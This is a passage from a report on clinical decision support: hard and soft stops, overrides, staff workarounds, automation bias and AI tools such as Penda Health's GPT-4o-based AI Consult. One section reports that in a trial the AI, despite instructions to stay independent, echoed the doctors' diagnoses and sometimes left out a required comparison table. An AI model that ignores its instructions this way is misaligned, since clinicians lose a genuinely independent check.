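In the milder form of hard stop, a second person can lift the block. Henry Ford Health, a group of five hospitals in Michigan, used this kind of block on tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea but many people carry harmlessly. If a patient has diarrhoea from laxatives, a positive test may lead to pointless treatment. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* (Shallal, Cherabuddi and colleagues,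 2023) describes how the software blocked such tests more than three days after admission unless the medical director of infection prevention, or a deputy, reviewed the case and approved the test.

Dispensing cabinets combine two of these options, with second-person approval by a pharmacist for most medicines and an override for a few urgent ones.

The strictest kind of hard stop is one that no staff member can override. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit. The pumps' hard limits stopped 160 attempts to give too much, including the most extreme doses, which were 7 to 29 times the maximum. Staff overrode 79% of the alerts at the soft upper limits, but soft-limit alerts still led them to reprogram or cancel 2,093 infusions.

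A nurse can bypass even a pump's hard limit by leaving the drug library and running the pump in basic mode, which has no drug limits. About 4% of the infusions in Souza's data ran in this mode. Souza and colleagues also attribute 68% of "good catches", alerts that led to reprogramming, to hard limits. But they counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, so the figure does not show how often the original setting was wrong.

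### The warfarin trial

The best-known test of a hard stop is a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2010. The stop blocked orders combining warfarin, an anticoagulant, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions" that research had shown to matter, so it was a good candidate for a block.

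In the trial described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals were randomly assigned to work under one of two systems from August 2006. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs, which was already normal practice. In the other group, the computer refused the second order. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, an infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts.

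The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. By this measure, 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group succeeded. In the control group, the computer recorded 148 orders that would have triggered the block, and 13.5% met the same test. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

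The university's ethics board first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group a block that seemed certain to work. After six months, it ended the trial early because the block had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, was never prescribed the preventive antibiotics they needed. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. None of the four was harmed as a result.

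The block delayed or prevented needed treatment for four of the 52 patients it affected, or one in 13. The measure of success also misses this kind of failure, because a doctor who gives up on a drug the patient needs does not reorder it within 10 minutes, and that counts as the desired response.

The alert's wording may have contributed. The alert told doctors with an urgent need for the antibiotic to phone the pharmacy, but it told those ordering warfarin only to stop the antibiotic. It did not mention that a patient might urgently need both.

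Strom and Schinnar say they could not tell whether the block in the trial did more harm than good, because nobody had examined the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. The board could see the delays but not the bleeding that the block might have prevented. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and about 300 patients a year continued to receive both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

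### Later evidence on hard stops

In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared adverse events, so they cannot show whether delays reduced the benefit.

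Newer reviews leave the same gap. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts in general. Almost all reported better prescribing, but in one, infections rose after an alert encouraged doctors to shorten preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which searched for research through 2024, describes the effect of interaction-checking software on patients as unproven.

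Westchester Medical Center in New York tried a soft stop and then a hard stop on *C. difficile* tests for patients taking laxatives. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026) report in *Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* that the soft stop did not lower the hospital's infection ratio, even though a doctor spent six months contacting every colleague who ignored it. The ratio fell only after the hospital introduced the hard stop.

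This result is less impressive than it looks because American hospitals count these infections by positive tests, so blocking tests lowers the count whether or not fewer patients are ill. Hospitals face financial penalties for high rates. Henry Ford's reported infection rate also fell, by 58%, but its researchers looked for missed cases and found no patient who had to return to hospital because of a delayed test.

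Henry Ford's results also show why a block may need exceptions. Staff obtained 289 overrides and did 248 of the tests, of which 26 were positive. Some of those 26 patients may only have been carriers, but doctors treated all of them. A block with no exceptions would have delayed or prevented their diagnosis. Nobody recorded how often the block appeared, so we can't tell how many doctors gave up without asking for an override.

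### Workarounds

Staff often work around software blocks. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied how this happens in barcode systems (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008). They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff at five American hospitals and analysed a month of override logs from four.

The nurses usually had practical reasons. Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, so nurses scanned spare copies of patients' barcodes elsewhere, and some wore several patients' barcodes on a sleeve. Others took the scanner into the room and left the cart in the corridor, so they could not see its warning when the medicine was for someone else. Some muted the alarms to let patients sleep.

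A workaround can be more dangerous than an override because it leaves a record that looks correct. If a nurse scans a copy of Mr Adams's barcode on her sleeve and gives his tablets to Mr Brown, the record shows that Mr Adams received his medicine after a successful check.

Most of the recorded overrides arose from scanning problems rather than disagreement with the software. Of the 31,772 medication overrides whose reasons Koppel and colleagues could classify, 77% were recorded only as a barcode that would not scan. Of 6,035 overrides of the patient check, 60% involved a missing or unreadable wristband. Better labels and wristbands would probably have done more for safety than stricter rules. The study is old, but *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, still lists faulty barcodes, unavailable devices and poor network connections among the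 obstacles.

Staff can also work around a requirement for second-person approval. Some hospitals required a second nurse to confirm high-risk medicines, and Koppel and colleagues found that the second nurse sometimes confirmed them without looking.

The Yale review found that blocks can also damage the record. In one study, researchers suspected that clinicians had entered false data to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. False entries are particularly harmful because other software then uses them, as with the weight in the heparin example. In another study, a note template required doctors to enter the purpose of chemotherapy before continuing. Some doctors avoided the template, and documentation did not increase.

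### How often staff are right to override

Soft stops have the opposite problem, since staff override most of them, including some that are right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. More recent figures are near the top of that range. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Severity labels do not seem to help much. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions.

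Staff may override many alerts because the alerts don't apply to the patient, so a high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. Dean Sittig, a professor of biomedical informatics, gives an example in Kusterbeck's *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (2023). A drug that interacts badly with another when swallowed may be harmless as a cream, but most alerts don't account for how the patient takes it. An alert may also involve a medicine that the patient has stopped taking but that is still on their list.

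To find out how many overrides are justified, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to review the charts. Across the studies in Poly's review, these chart reviewers judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly appropriate (63% to 100%), but the range for drug interaction alerts was 0% to 95%.

A range that wide probably reflects the reviewers' standards as well as the doctors' decisions. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018), a study of six American intensive care units, classed an override of a drug interaction alert as inappropriate if the combination could harm the patient, even if such harm was rare. A doctor might reasonably accept a rare risk and monitor the patient for it.

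That study looked at overrides for which doctors and other prescribers gave "Inaccurate warning" as their reason. Even by its strict standard, they were right in 61 of 93 cases (66%). They were right about 40 of 48 allergy alerts, often because the patient had already taken the drug safely, but about none of the 15 interaction alerts. Clinicians who say the software is wrong may therefore be mistaken. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay, so the next doctor would face most of the same false alerts.

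Inappropriate overrides hurt patients. All five studies in Poly's review that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after such overrides. Alert fatigue contributes to this, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Removing false alerts helps whether a hospital lets staff dismiss warnings or blocks the order, because staff have fewer warnings to dismiss and blocks delay fewer legitimate orders.

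### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a rule triggers 1,000 alerts a year and 50 of them (5%) flag real errors. With a soft stop, staff wrongly override 40% of those 50 alerts, so 20 errors reach patients. If each error causes 10 units of harm, the total harm with the soft stop is 200 units a year.

A hard stop prevents all 50 errors, but it also blocks 950 legitimate orders. If 95 of those are urgent and each delay does 3 units of harm, the hard stop does 285 units of harm in total, so the soft stop is better.

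Now suppose that half of the alerts are correct. With a soft stop, staff wrongly override 200 of the 500 correct alerts, which causes 2,000 units of harm. A hard stop blocks 500 legitimate orders. If a tenth of these are urgent, as before, the 50 delays cause 150 units of harm, so the hard stop is now much better.

In general, let *p* be the share of alerts that are right, *w* the share of right alerts that staff override and *h* the harm from each error that gets through. Let *u* be the share of wrongly blocked orders that are urgent and *d* the harm from each delay. The hard stop is better when:

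*p·w·h > (1 − p)·u·d*

With these figures, the two options are equal when about 7% of alerts are correct, so the choice is close for the 5% rule. If staff wrongly overrode 60% of its correct alerts, the soft stop's total would be 300 units and the hard stop would be better. That is quite possible, given that staff dismiss about 90% of some kinds of alert. But the calculation leaves out the 855 blocked orders that were not urgent. Counting a tenth of a unit for the phone calls and waiting caused by each one would add about 86 units to the hard stop's total. The calculation also assumes that nobody finds a workaround. When the result is this close, making the rule more accurate will do more good than changing the type of stop.

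Second-person approval could cause less harm than either. Suppose the approver answers within minutes, which cuts the harm from each urgent delay to half a unit, but approves one error in ten. The table gives the total harm in units, including for the case where nobody answers quickly and each urgent delay again causes 3 units of harm.

| Type of stop | 5% of alerts right | 50% of alerts right |
|---|---|---|
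| Soft stop | 200 | 2,000 |
| Hard stop with no exceptions | 285 | 150 |
| Approval, with a quick answer | 98 | 525 |
| Approval, without a quick answer | 335 | 650 |

For the inaccurate rule, requiring approval is the best option if someone answers the phone and the worst if nobody does. For the accurate rule, a hard stop with no exceptions is best, because most of the cases an approver reviewed would be real errors, and the approver would let some through.

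### Criteria for choosing a stop

Whether staff may override a block should depend partly on its accuracy, meaning the share of blocked orders that are really wrong at that hospital and threshold. Hard stops are easiest to justify for extreme values. The software at UCSF allowed an order for 38½ antibiotic tablets at once, which hardly any patient could need, so a hard stop at that level would almost never block a legitimate order. A dose slightly above the usual range is often deliberate and should trigger a soft stop at most. One rule can have both a soft and a hard limit, as infusion pumps do. Most alerts from Epic's newer sepsis score are false, so they may justify a prompt to examine the patient but not a treatment that the nurse cannot pause.

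Whether staff may override the software should depend partly on urgency. A *C. difficile* test can usually wait for a phone call, but a drug to raise dangerously low blood pressure cannot. The same drug can be urgent for one patient and routine for another, so a list of urgent drugs will be wrong for some patients. The person ordering should be able to declare the need urgent.

*Reversibility.* A hospital has to compare the harm from going ahead with the harm from waiting. A doctor can order a postponed test tomorrow but can't take back an injected overdose like Felicity's. The risk of permanent harm from the order is a reason for a harder stop, while the same risk from a delay is a reason for an easier override. A quick second opinion is most useful when both could cause permanent harm, as with a patient who urgently needs an anticoagulant but may bleed. Sometimes a doctor can also give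 a dose within the limit while a colleague checks the rest.

Software is often wrong because it lacks a fact that a person knows. Adam Hart could see the dialysis catheter that made the standard fluids dangerous, so he should have been able to pause the treatment himself. When a specialist knows the missing fact, that specialist should be the approver. In Felicity's case, the approver should have been someone who knew the agreed dose. An approver who sees only what the prescriber sees adds a delay but no independent check.

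### Emergency routes at night

If a patient could urgently need something that the software blocks, staff need a way to override the block at any hour. Henry Ford's medical director could delegate approvals, which is sensible because no single expert can be available every night. If a hospital's pharmacy closes in the evening, an inaccurate rule should not hold up an order until a pharmacist can approve it in the morning. When the pharmacy closes, the hospital could switch that rule to a soft stop, which staff can override by entering a reason.

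Dispensing cabinets offer a faster model, since the nurse can take certain medicines at once, but an override meant for emergencies can become routine. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of research on the cabinets, describes nurses who often used the override for medicines that were not urgent and so bypassed the pharmacist. The causes included queues at the cabinet and confusion about what the rules allowed. In one American case, the nurse RaDonda Vaught took out the wrong drug using an override, and the patient died.

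Slow supply creates the same temptation. In *Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets*, a survey at two hospitals in Qatar, nurses wrote 37 comments complaining of slow prescriptions, especially urgent ones. Policy there required staff to give urgent medicines within 30 minutes of the prescription. Restricting the override without speeding up the pharmacy would leave patients waiting for urgent medicines.

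One proposal in the cabinet review is to tie the override to the reason for giving the drug. A nurse could then use it to take out a sedative to treat a seizure, for example, but not to give a late routine dose. The hospital can also limit an emergency release to a single dose and have a pharmacist review it the next morning. Override logs will show whether staff use overrides only in emergencies.

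The route also has to work when equipment fails. Koppel and colleagues found that barcode systems slowed emergency treatment when a battery died, and that nurses sometimes had no electronic order to scan against because urgent or spoken orders were not yet in the system. A hospital can test its route by timing how long a night nurse takes to get an urgent drug for a dummy patient with the computer offline and the usual approver unavailable. The block is not safe for a drug that patients may need within five minutes if the route takes 40.

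## Designing the screen and the workflow so that errors are noticed

An override helps only when someone notices that the software's output is wrong. Noticing an error depends partly on the screen and the workflow, including whether clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's advice.

### Judging the case first

People tend to move towards an answer they have already seen, so one remedy is to have clinicians commit to their own answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested doctors answering before and after seeing the AI's diagnoses, using 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group could read the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary references, then pasted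 their answers into the AI. They read its analysis, with a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, and kept or changed their answers.

Doctors scored 75% without the AI, 82% when they saw its answer after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did about 9% better.

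Although this result looks bad for judging first, the trial does not show whether judging first helps doctors catch bad advice. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors it was helping. When advice is usually right, anything that makes doctors more likely to follow it will raise their scores. The same influence would lower their scores when the advice is wrong, which the trial was not designed to measure.

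Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's analysis also leaves a record of their unaided judgment. In the second-opinion group, the score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the analysis and fell in 12. This count isn't possible for the other group, because those doctors never wrote down an unaided answer. A hospital that wants to know how often staff abandon correct decisions after seeing its software's output needs such a record for at least a sample of cases.

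The AI could also be influenced by the doctor's answers. It was instructed to analyse each case before considering them, but its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had those answers, compared with 3% when it did not. The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), also reports that in 10% of second-opinion cases the AI left out the comparison table its instructions required. A prompt is therefore a weak way to keep two opinions independent. It would be safer to run the AI on the case alone, store its answer, and show it only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

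### Showing evidence

Explanations may not help clinicians recognise a bad output, though designers often hope they will. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise two 2023 studies of this in *AI Consilium*. In a randomised study of written cases by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations from a language model made doctors agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

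In Chanda's dermatology experiment, doctors mostly gave up correct answers when a quoted passage seemed to support the assistant's wrong answer. Explanations seem to make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right.

Many explanations are themselves approximations. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a common method in which a second, simpler model estimates which features influenced the first. In one study, researchers applied this method to three models that classified dementia from brain scans. The explanations highlighted partly different brain regions for each model, though all three were more than 82% accurate. A doctor looking at one of these images would learn little about whether the diagnosis was correct.

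Leaving out explanations may also lead staff to ignore correct alerts. Hildt describes a Danish trial in which software listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving a reason. The software recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers identified. Dispatchers may have ignored correct alerts because the software gave no reasons or because it raised many false alarms, and nobody has investigated which mattered more.

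A better approach is probably to show facts that the clinician can check against the patient. In the heparin example, "154 kg, entered in the emergency department" beside the dose would let a nurse see that the weight was wrong. In the kidney example, seeing last week's creatinine of 3.4 beside today's 1.0 would lead the clinician to ask why it had fallen so far. An argument for the recommendation doesn't allow these checks. The screen should also show facts that count against the output, because a list of only supporting facts would persuade people the way the passages in Chanda's experiment did.

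### Stating uncertainty

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of clinicians working with language models and recommends screens that show uncertainty and make checking easier. The advice is sensible, but it does not come from a trial of such screens.

The nearest evidence comes from AI Consult, a language-model tool that reviews clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. It marks each part of a visit green, yellow or red to show how serious any suspected problems are. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) asked doctors who did not know about the tool to look for errors in a sample of visits, and compared their findings with the final colours.

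| Part of the visit | Errors when red | Errors when yellow | Errors when green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about the choice of tests. The doctors found fault with a third of the treatment plans marked green, so a clinician who takes green to mean "safe" would be relying on it too much.

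A sepsis score on its own can also mislead staff, because the same score means different things at different hospitals. It is more useful to show a message such as "About one in five patients with this alert has sepsis", which gives a nurse a reason to examine the patient without suggesting that the diagnosis is settled. The hospital has to calculate that figure from its own patients' data. The screen should also show when data are missing, so that staff don't take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

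### Making a check shorter

In the Australian experiment with 120 medical students, the prescribing system had a built-in drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) uses the logs to show who consulted it. The paper leaves out the scenarios with interruptions, so its error rates differ slightly from those of the original study.

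| Software | Students who opened the reference for the dangerous medicine | Missed the danger after opening it | Missed the danger without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 35% | 57% |
| Warned about the dangerous medicine | 44% | 8% | 9% |
| Flagged a safe medicine instead | 15% | 46% | 83% |

When the software flagged a safe medicine, 49% of students looked that medicine up, but only 15% looked up the dangerous one it had not flagged. Students checked flagged medicines about as often as they would have without the software, but seldom checked the rest. An alert on one line of a prescription may make errors on the other lines easier to miss.

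Every student worked with and without the software, and the researchers rotated the scenarios, so the faulty software almost certainly caused the fall in checking. It is less certain that the fall in checking caused the extra errors, because students who opened the reference may already have been suspicious. Lyell and colleagues still consider a causal link very likely.

More checking would have solved only part of the problem. If students with the faulty software had opened the reference as often as students without software did, and if opening it had helped them as much as it helped those who did open it, their miss rate would have fallen from 77% to about 65%. That is still well above the 47% miss rate without software.

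Nearly half of the students who opened the right page still missed the danger. Each page covered everything about a medicine, and students had to find the relevant warning and connect it to the patient. A link to a reference leaves them with most of this work. The screen could instead show the one relevant sentence beside the patient's own value, for example "Reduce the dose if kidney function is below 30" next to "20, measured Tuesday". Because faulty software might choose the wrong sentence, the full page should stay one click away. The screen should also list which medicines the software checked and for what, so that the student knows what still needs checking.

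### What the override offers

A clinician who rejects a recommendation still has to treat the patient, and a "dismiss" button does not help with that. The best test of offering alternatives is *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The tool it tested suggests a main treatment and alternatives, and states what would have to be true of the patient for each to be suitable. The researchers asked 250 doctors to write treatment plans for nine cases each, and scored the plans from 0 to 100 on how fully they met specialists' requirements. The average score was 53 without help, 61 with a searchable reference and 66 with the tool. The largest improvement was in naming alternatives and the conditions for using them.

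The scoring somewhat favoured the tool, because plans scored higher for stating conditions and the tool's text contains many. The doctors also treated no patients in the study. Still, the study suggests that doctors consider more options when the software presents more than one.

There is less evidence for asking staff to give a reason when they override an alert. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (2026) lists this among the measures that other researchers recommend, along with independent second checks for high-risk decisions. A short reason is most useful when it gives the next person specific information. For example, "on dialysis" would stop a night nurse from starting the same treatment again, but "clinical judgement" would not. Selecting "wrong data" should let staff correct the entry, or the alert will return.

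The override should also give the name and number of someone on duty who can help. In the antibiotic overdose at UCSF, the nurse had a doubt but did not feel free to interrupt anyone.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

AI Consult combines several of these features in ordinary care. Most clinicians at Penda are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when they clicked a button. They used that version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The version introduced in January 2025 runs GPT-4o in the background and reviews the note each time the clinician finishes a field, so the clinician has written down a judgement before the tool responds. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open. A red warning is a soft stop, which the clinician must acknowledge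 but can then leave unresolved.

Penda based much of the tool's design on watching people use it. At first the tool reviewed the visit when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it, so Penda moved the review earlier. Early versions had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Red warnings about incomplete histories were so frequent that Penda relaxed the criteria.

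Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a serious warning unresolved. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded the warnings but did not show them. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed experienced colleagues as coaches and sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved warnings, ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red warnings, which suggests that they were learning from it.

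In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The doctors who judged the errors saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes and not in the care. They also often disagreed about what counted as an error. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better did not differ significantly (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and co-wrote it.

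Copying the ranking is risky because it counts every unresolved warning against the clinician, including any the clinician was right to reject. A hospital that wants such a measure should count only warnings that a reviewer has judged correct.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed to measure patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures. Its results rule out a very large benefit but leave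 a modest one possible. Reviewers again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

A panel of Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. According to the paper's diagram, the panel considered only 18 of the 232 refusals justified. The panel worked from records and may have missed good reasons that nobody wrote down, but the gap is too large for that to explain fully. The main problem in these clinics was that staff ignored good warnings. The sample included only 42 poor warnings, so the trial provides little evidence of how staff respond to them.

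Bad advice was apparently more common in the earlier version. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), doctors who reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found none. The difference is too large to be chance, so the reviewers probably applied different standards. A hospital should not rely only on its own audit or the supplier's.

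Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinician who said the tool helped her catch a condition in a child who otherwise "would have just gone home." A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. We can't tell from one story how often this happens, but the trial could easily miss such cases, because a child sent home with an undiagnosed condition may seem well for more than 14 days.

### From clinics to hospitals

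The workflow should carry over best to hospitals, where doctors also write notes and orders before acting on them. Software can therefore comment on a judgement they have already made without adding a step. The lessons about timing should carry over too, so a warning about an order should appear before the doctor explains the plan to the patient or the nurse prepares the drug.

The results themselves apply less well to hospitals. A visit at Penda typically lasts 11 minutes and usually involves one clinician. A hospital order passes through several people, each of whom may assume that someone else has dealt with the warning. An unresolved red warning should therefore stay attached to the order, along with the clinician's reason for leaving it. Hospital patients are also sicker, and their doctors more often use unusual doses on purpose, so thresholds that worked at Penda could produce many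 more false alarms. Hospital doctors have more training than clinical officers and may gain less from correct advice.

AI Consult also works from what the clinician has typed, so in a hospital it would not be an independent check against wrong-record errors.

### Why training and reminders do little alone

The researchers had warned the Australian students that the software could be wrong, told them to believe the drug reference over it, and asked them to take as much care as they would with a real patient. When the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine, 85% still did not look it up. In the Pakistani trial, the 20-hour course on AI did not stop doctors from following planted errors either. Lyell and colleagues write that automation bias has been "stubbornly resistant" to attempts to reduce it, including prompts to verify.

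A general warning fails because it does not show staff which output to doubt. Suppose a nurse sees 60 outputs in a shift, one of which is wrong, and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking them all would take two hours, and 59 of the checks would find no error. The nurse will reasonably stop checking most of them, even when reminded. A design can make checking more practical by cutting each check to ten seconds or by showing which outputs rest on doubtful data.

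Training also did little by itself to make staff follow good advice. During the first month at Penda, clinicians had training but no coaching, and treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger reduction came after Penda added coaching and fixed the delays at about the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects. Training is still necessary because staff have to know what the colours mean and how to use the override, but it works best when it teaches a specific check that the screen makes easy.

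### The cost of extra steps

Extra steps may take time and make clinicians less likely to benefit from correct advice, and Everett's trial gives some support to these concerns. Doctors who judged the case first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about half an hour over 20 patients. Doctors who judged first also did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps.

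Whether clinicians should judge first depends on how often the software is right. In the earlier invented example, right advice added 15 points to clinicians' accuracy and wrong advice took away 30. Suppose that judging first makes clinicians less swayed by the advice, so that right advice adds only 12 points and wrong advice takes away only 15. The extra step then lowers accuracy by 3 points when the software is right and raises it by 15 when the software is wrong, so it improves average accuracy only if the software is right less than 83% of the time (15 ÷ 18).

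The step reduces the overall gain from 10.5 points to 9.3 when the software is right 90% of the time, and increases it from 1.5 points to 3.9 when the software is right 70% of the time. But if the errors that wrong advice causes do three times as much harm as the errors that right advice prevents, the step is worth taking for any software that is right less than 94% of the time. So the objection is correct only when the software is accurate and the decision is minor, with no risk of permanent harm.

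Some safeguards take hardly any time. The median visit in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. The meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues also found no overall difference in time, but that estimate came from only three studies and is compatible with an increase or decrease of four or five minutes.

Hospitals can also free up time for useful checks by removing useless alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes how Sheba Medical Center in Israel introduced MedAware, a commercial system that uses machine learning to find prescribing errors. MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system and led to more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. Dismissing a hundred alerts at five seconds each takes more than eight minutes, so replacing them with one good alert and a one-minute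 check would save more than seven minutes.

### A sepsis alert, rewritten

The two alerts below are illustrations, and a hospital's own specialists would have to decide the clinical content. Many sepsis alerts look something like this:

> **SEPSIS ALERT: score 41**
>
> Start sepsis protocol. Give 2,100 ml of intravenous fluid now.
>
> Accept / Dismiss

The nurse cannot see what triggered the alert or how often such alerts are right. The alert does not account for patients whose kidneys cannot clear the fluid, like the woman Adam Hart was told to treat. The nurse can only give the fluid or dismiss the alert, and dismissing it could look like refusing to treat sepsis.

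A better version might read:

A sepsis alert can be designed to help staff notice errors by showing the data behind it and prompting them to check the patient before treatment. For example, an alert headed "Possible sepsis: examine the patient now" could list its triggers (blood pressure 82/45 and pulse 118 at 14:10, temperature 38.6 °C at 13:55), along with a note that there is no blood count yet and that about one in five patients with this alert has sepsis. Staff would then look and ask whether the patient has kidney failure or a dialysis catheter. If the answer is no, they would give 2,100 ml of fluid, and the screen would show the basis for that dose (30 ml per kg, using a weight of 70 kg measured today). If the answer is yes or they are not sure, they would hold the full dose and call the doctor to the bedside immediately. The screen would list options such as a small dose with repeated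 checks or a drug to raise blood pressure. Staff could also pause or disagree with the alert by selecting "another cause", "already treated", "wrong data" or "other", and the same part of the screen would show whom to contact (Dr Shah, extension 4417, until 20:00).

The triggers are facts that the nurse can check. If the blood pressure cuff had slipped, a second reading would show it. The weight appears beside the dose for the same reason. The question about kidney failure comes before the dose, and the nurse answers it by looking at the patient because the record may omit the diagnosis or contain someone else's results. The nurse does not have to write down a diagnosis first, since low blood pressure leaves little time for that.

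The new version takes longer to read, and nurses may get used to clicking "no" without looking, just as doctors clicked through the alert that showed a patient's name. "Not sure" is safe only if the doctor comes within minutes, because a patient with sepsis and healthy kidneys may need the fluid urgently. Adding a question about heart failure would protect more patients but make the alert even longer.

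A hospital can test both versions in a simulation before choosing one. Some of the simulated patients should have a dialysis catheter that the record does not mention, and others should have healthy kidneys and need fluid at once. The new alert is better if fewer nurses give the full dose to the first group and the second group gets its fluid about as quickly as with the old alert.

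## Protecting staff who override from blame and punishment

The redesigned sepsis alert lets a nurse withhold the fluids and call a doctor. If the patient turns out to have needed the fluids, managers may blame the nurse for overriding correct software. If the nurse gives the fluids and they flood the patient's lungs, the same managers may ask why a trained nurse followed software that was wrong. Liz Ortega, a member of California's state assembly, calls this a "double bind" in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*.

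The two risks are unequal because staff rarely get credit for a correct override. When the override is correct, the patient comes to no harm and nobody investigates, but if a patient dies after staff dismiss an alert, the dismissal remains on record.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Researchers have studied part of this problem by giving members of the public short malpractice cases and asking whether the doctor should be legally responsible for the harm.

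*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment with 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. In all four versions the patient came to harm.

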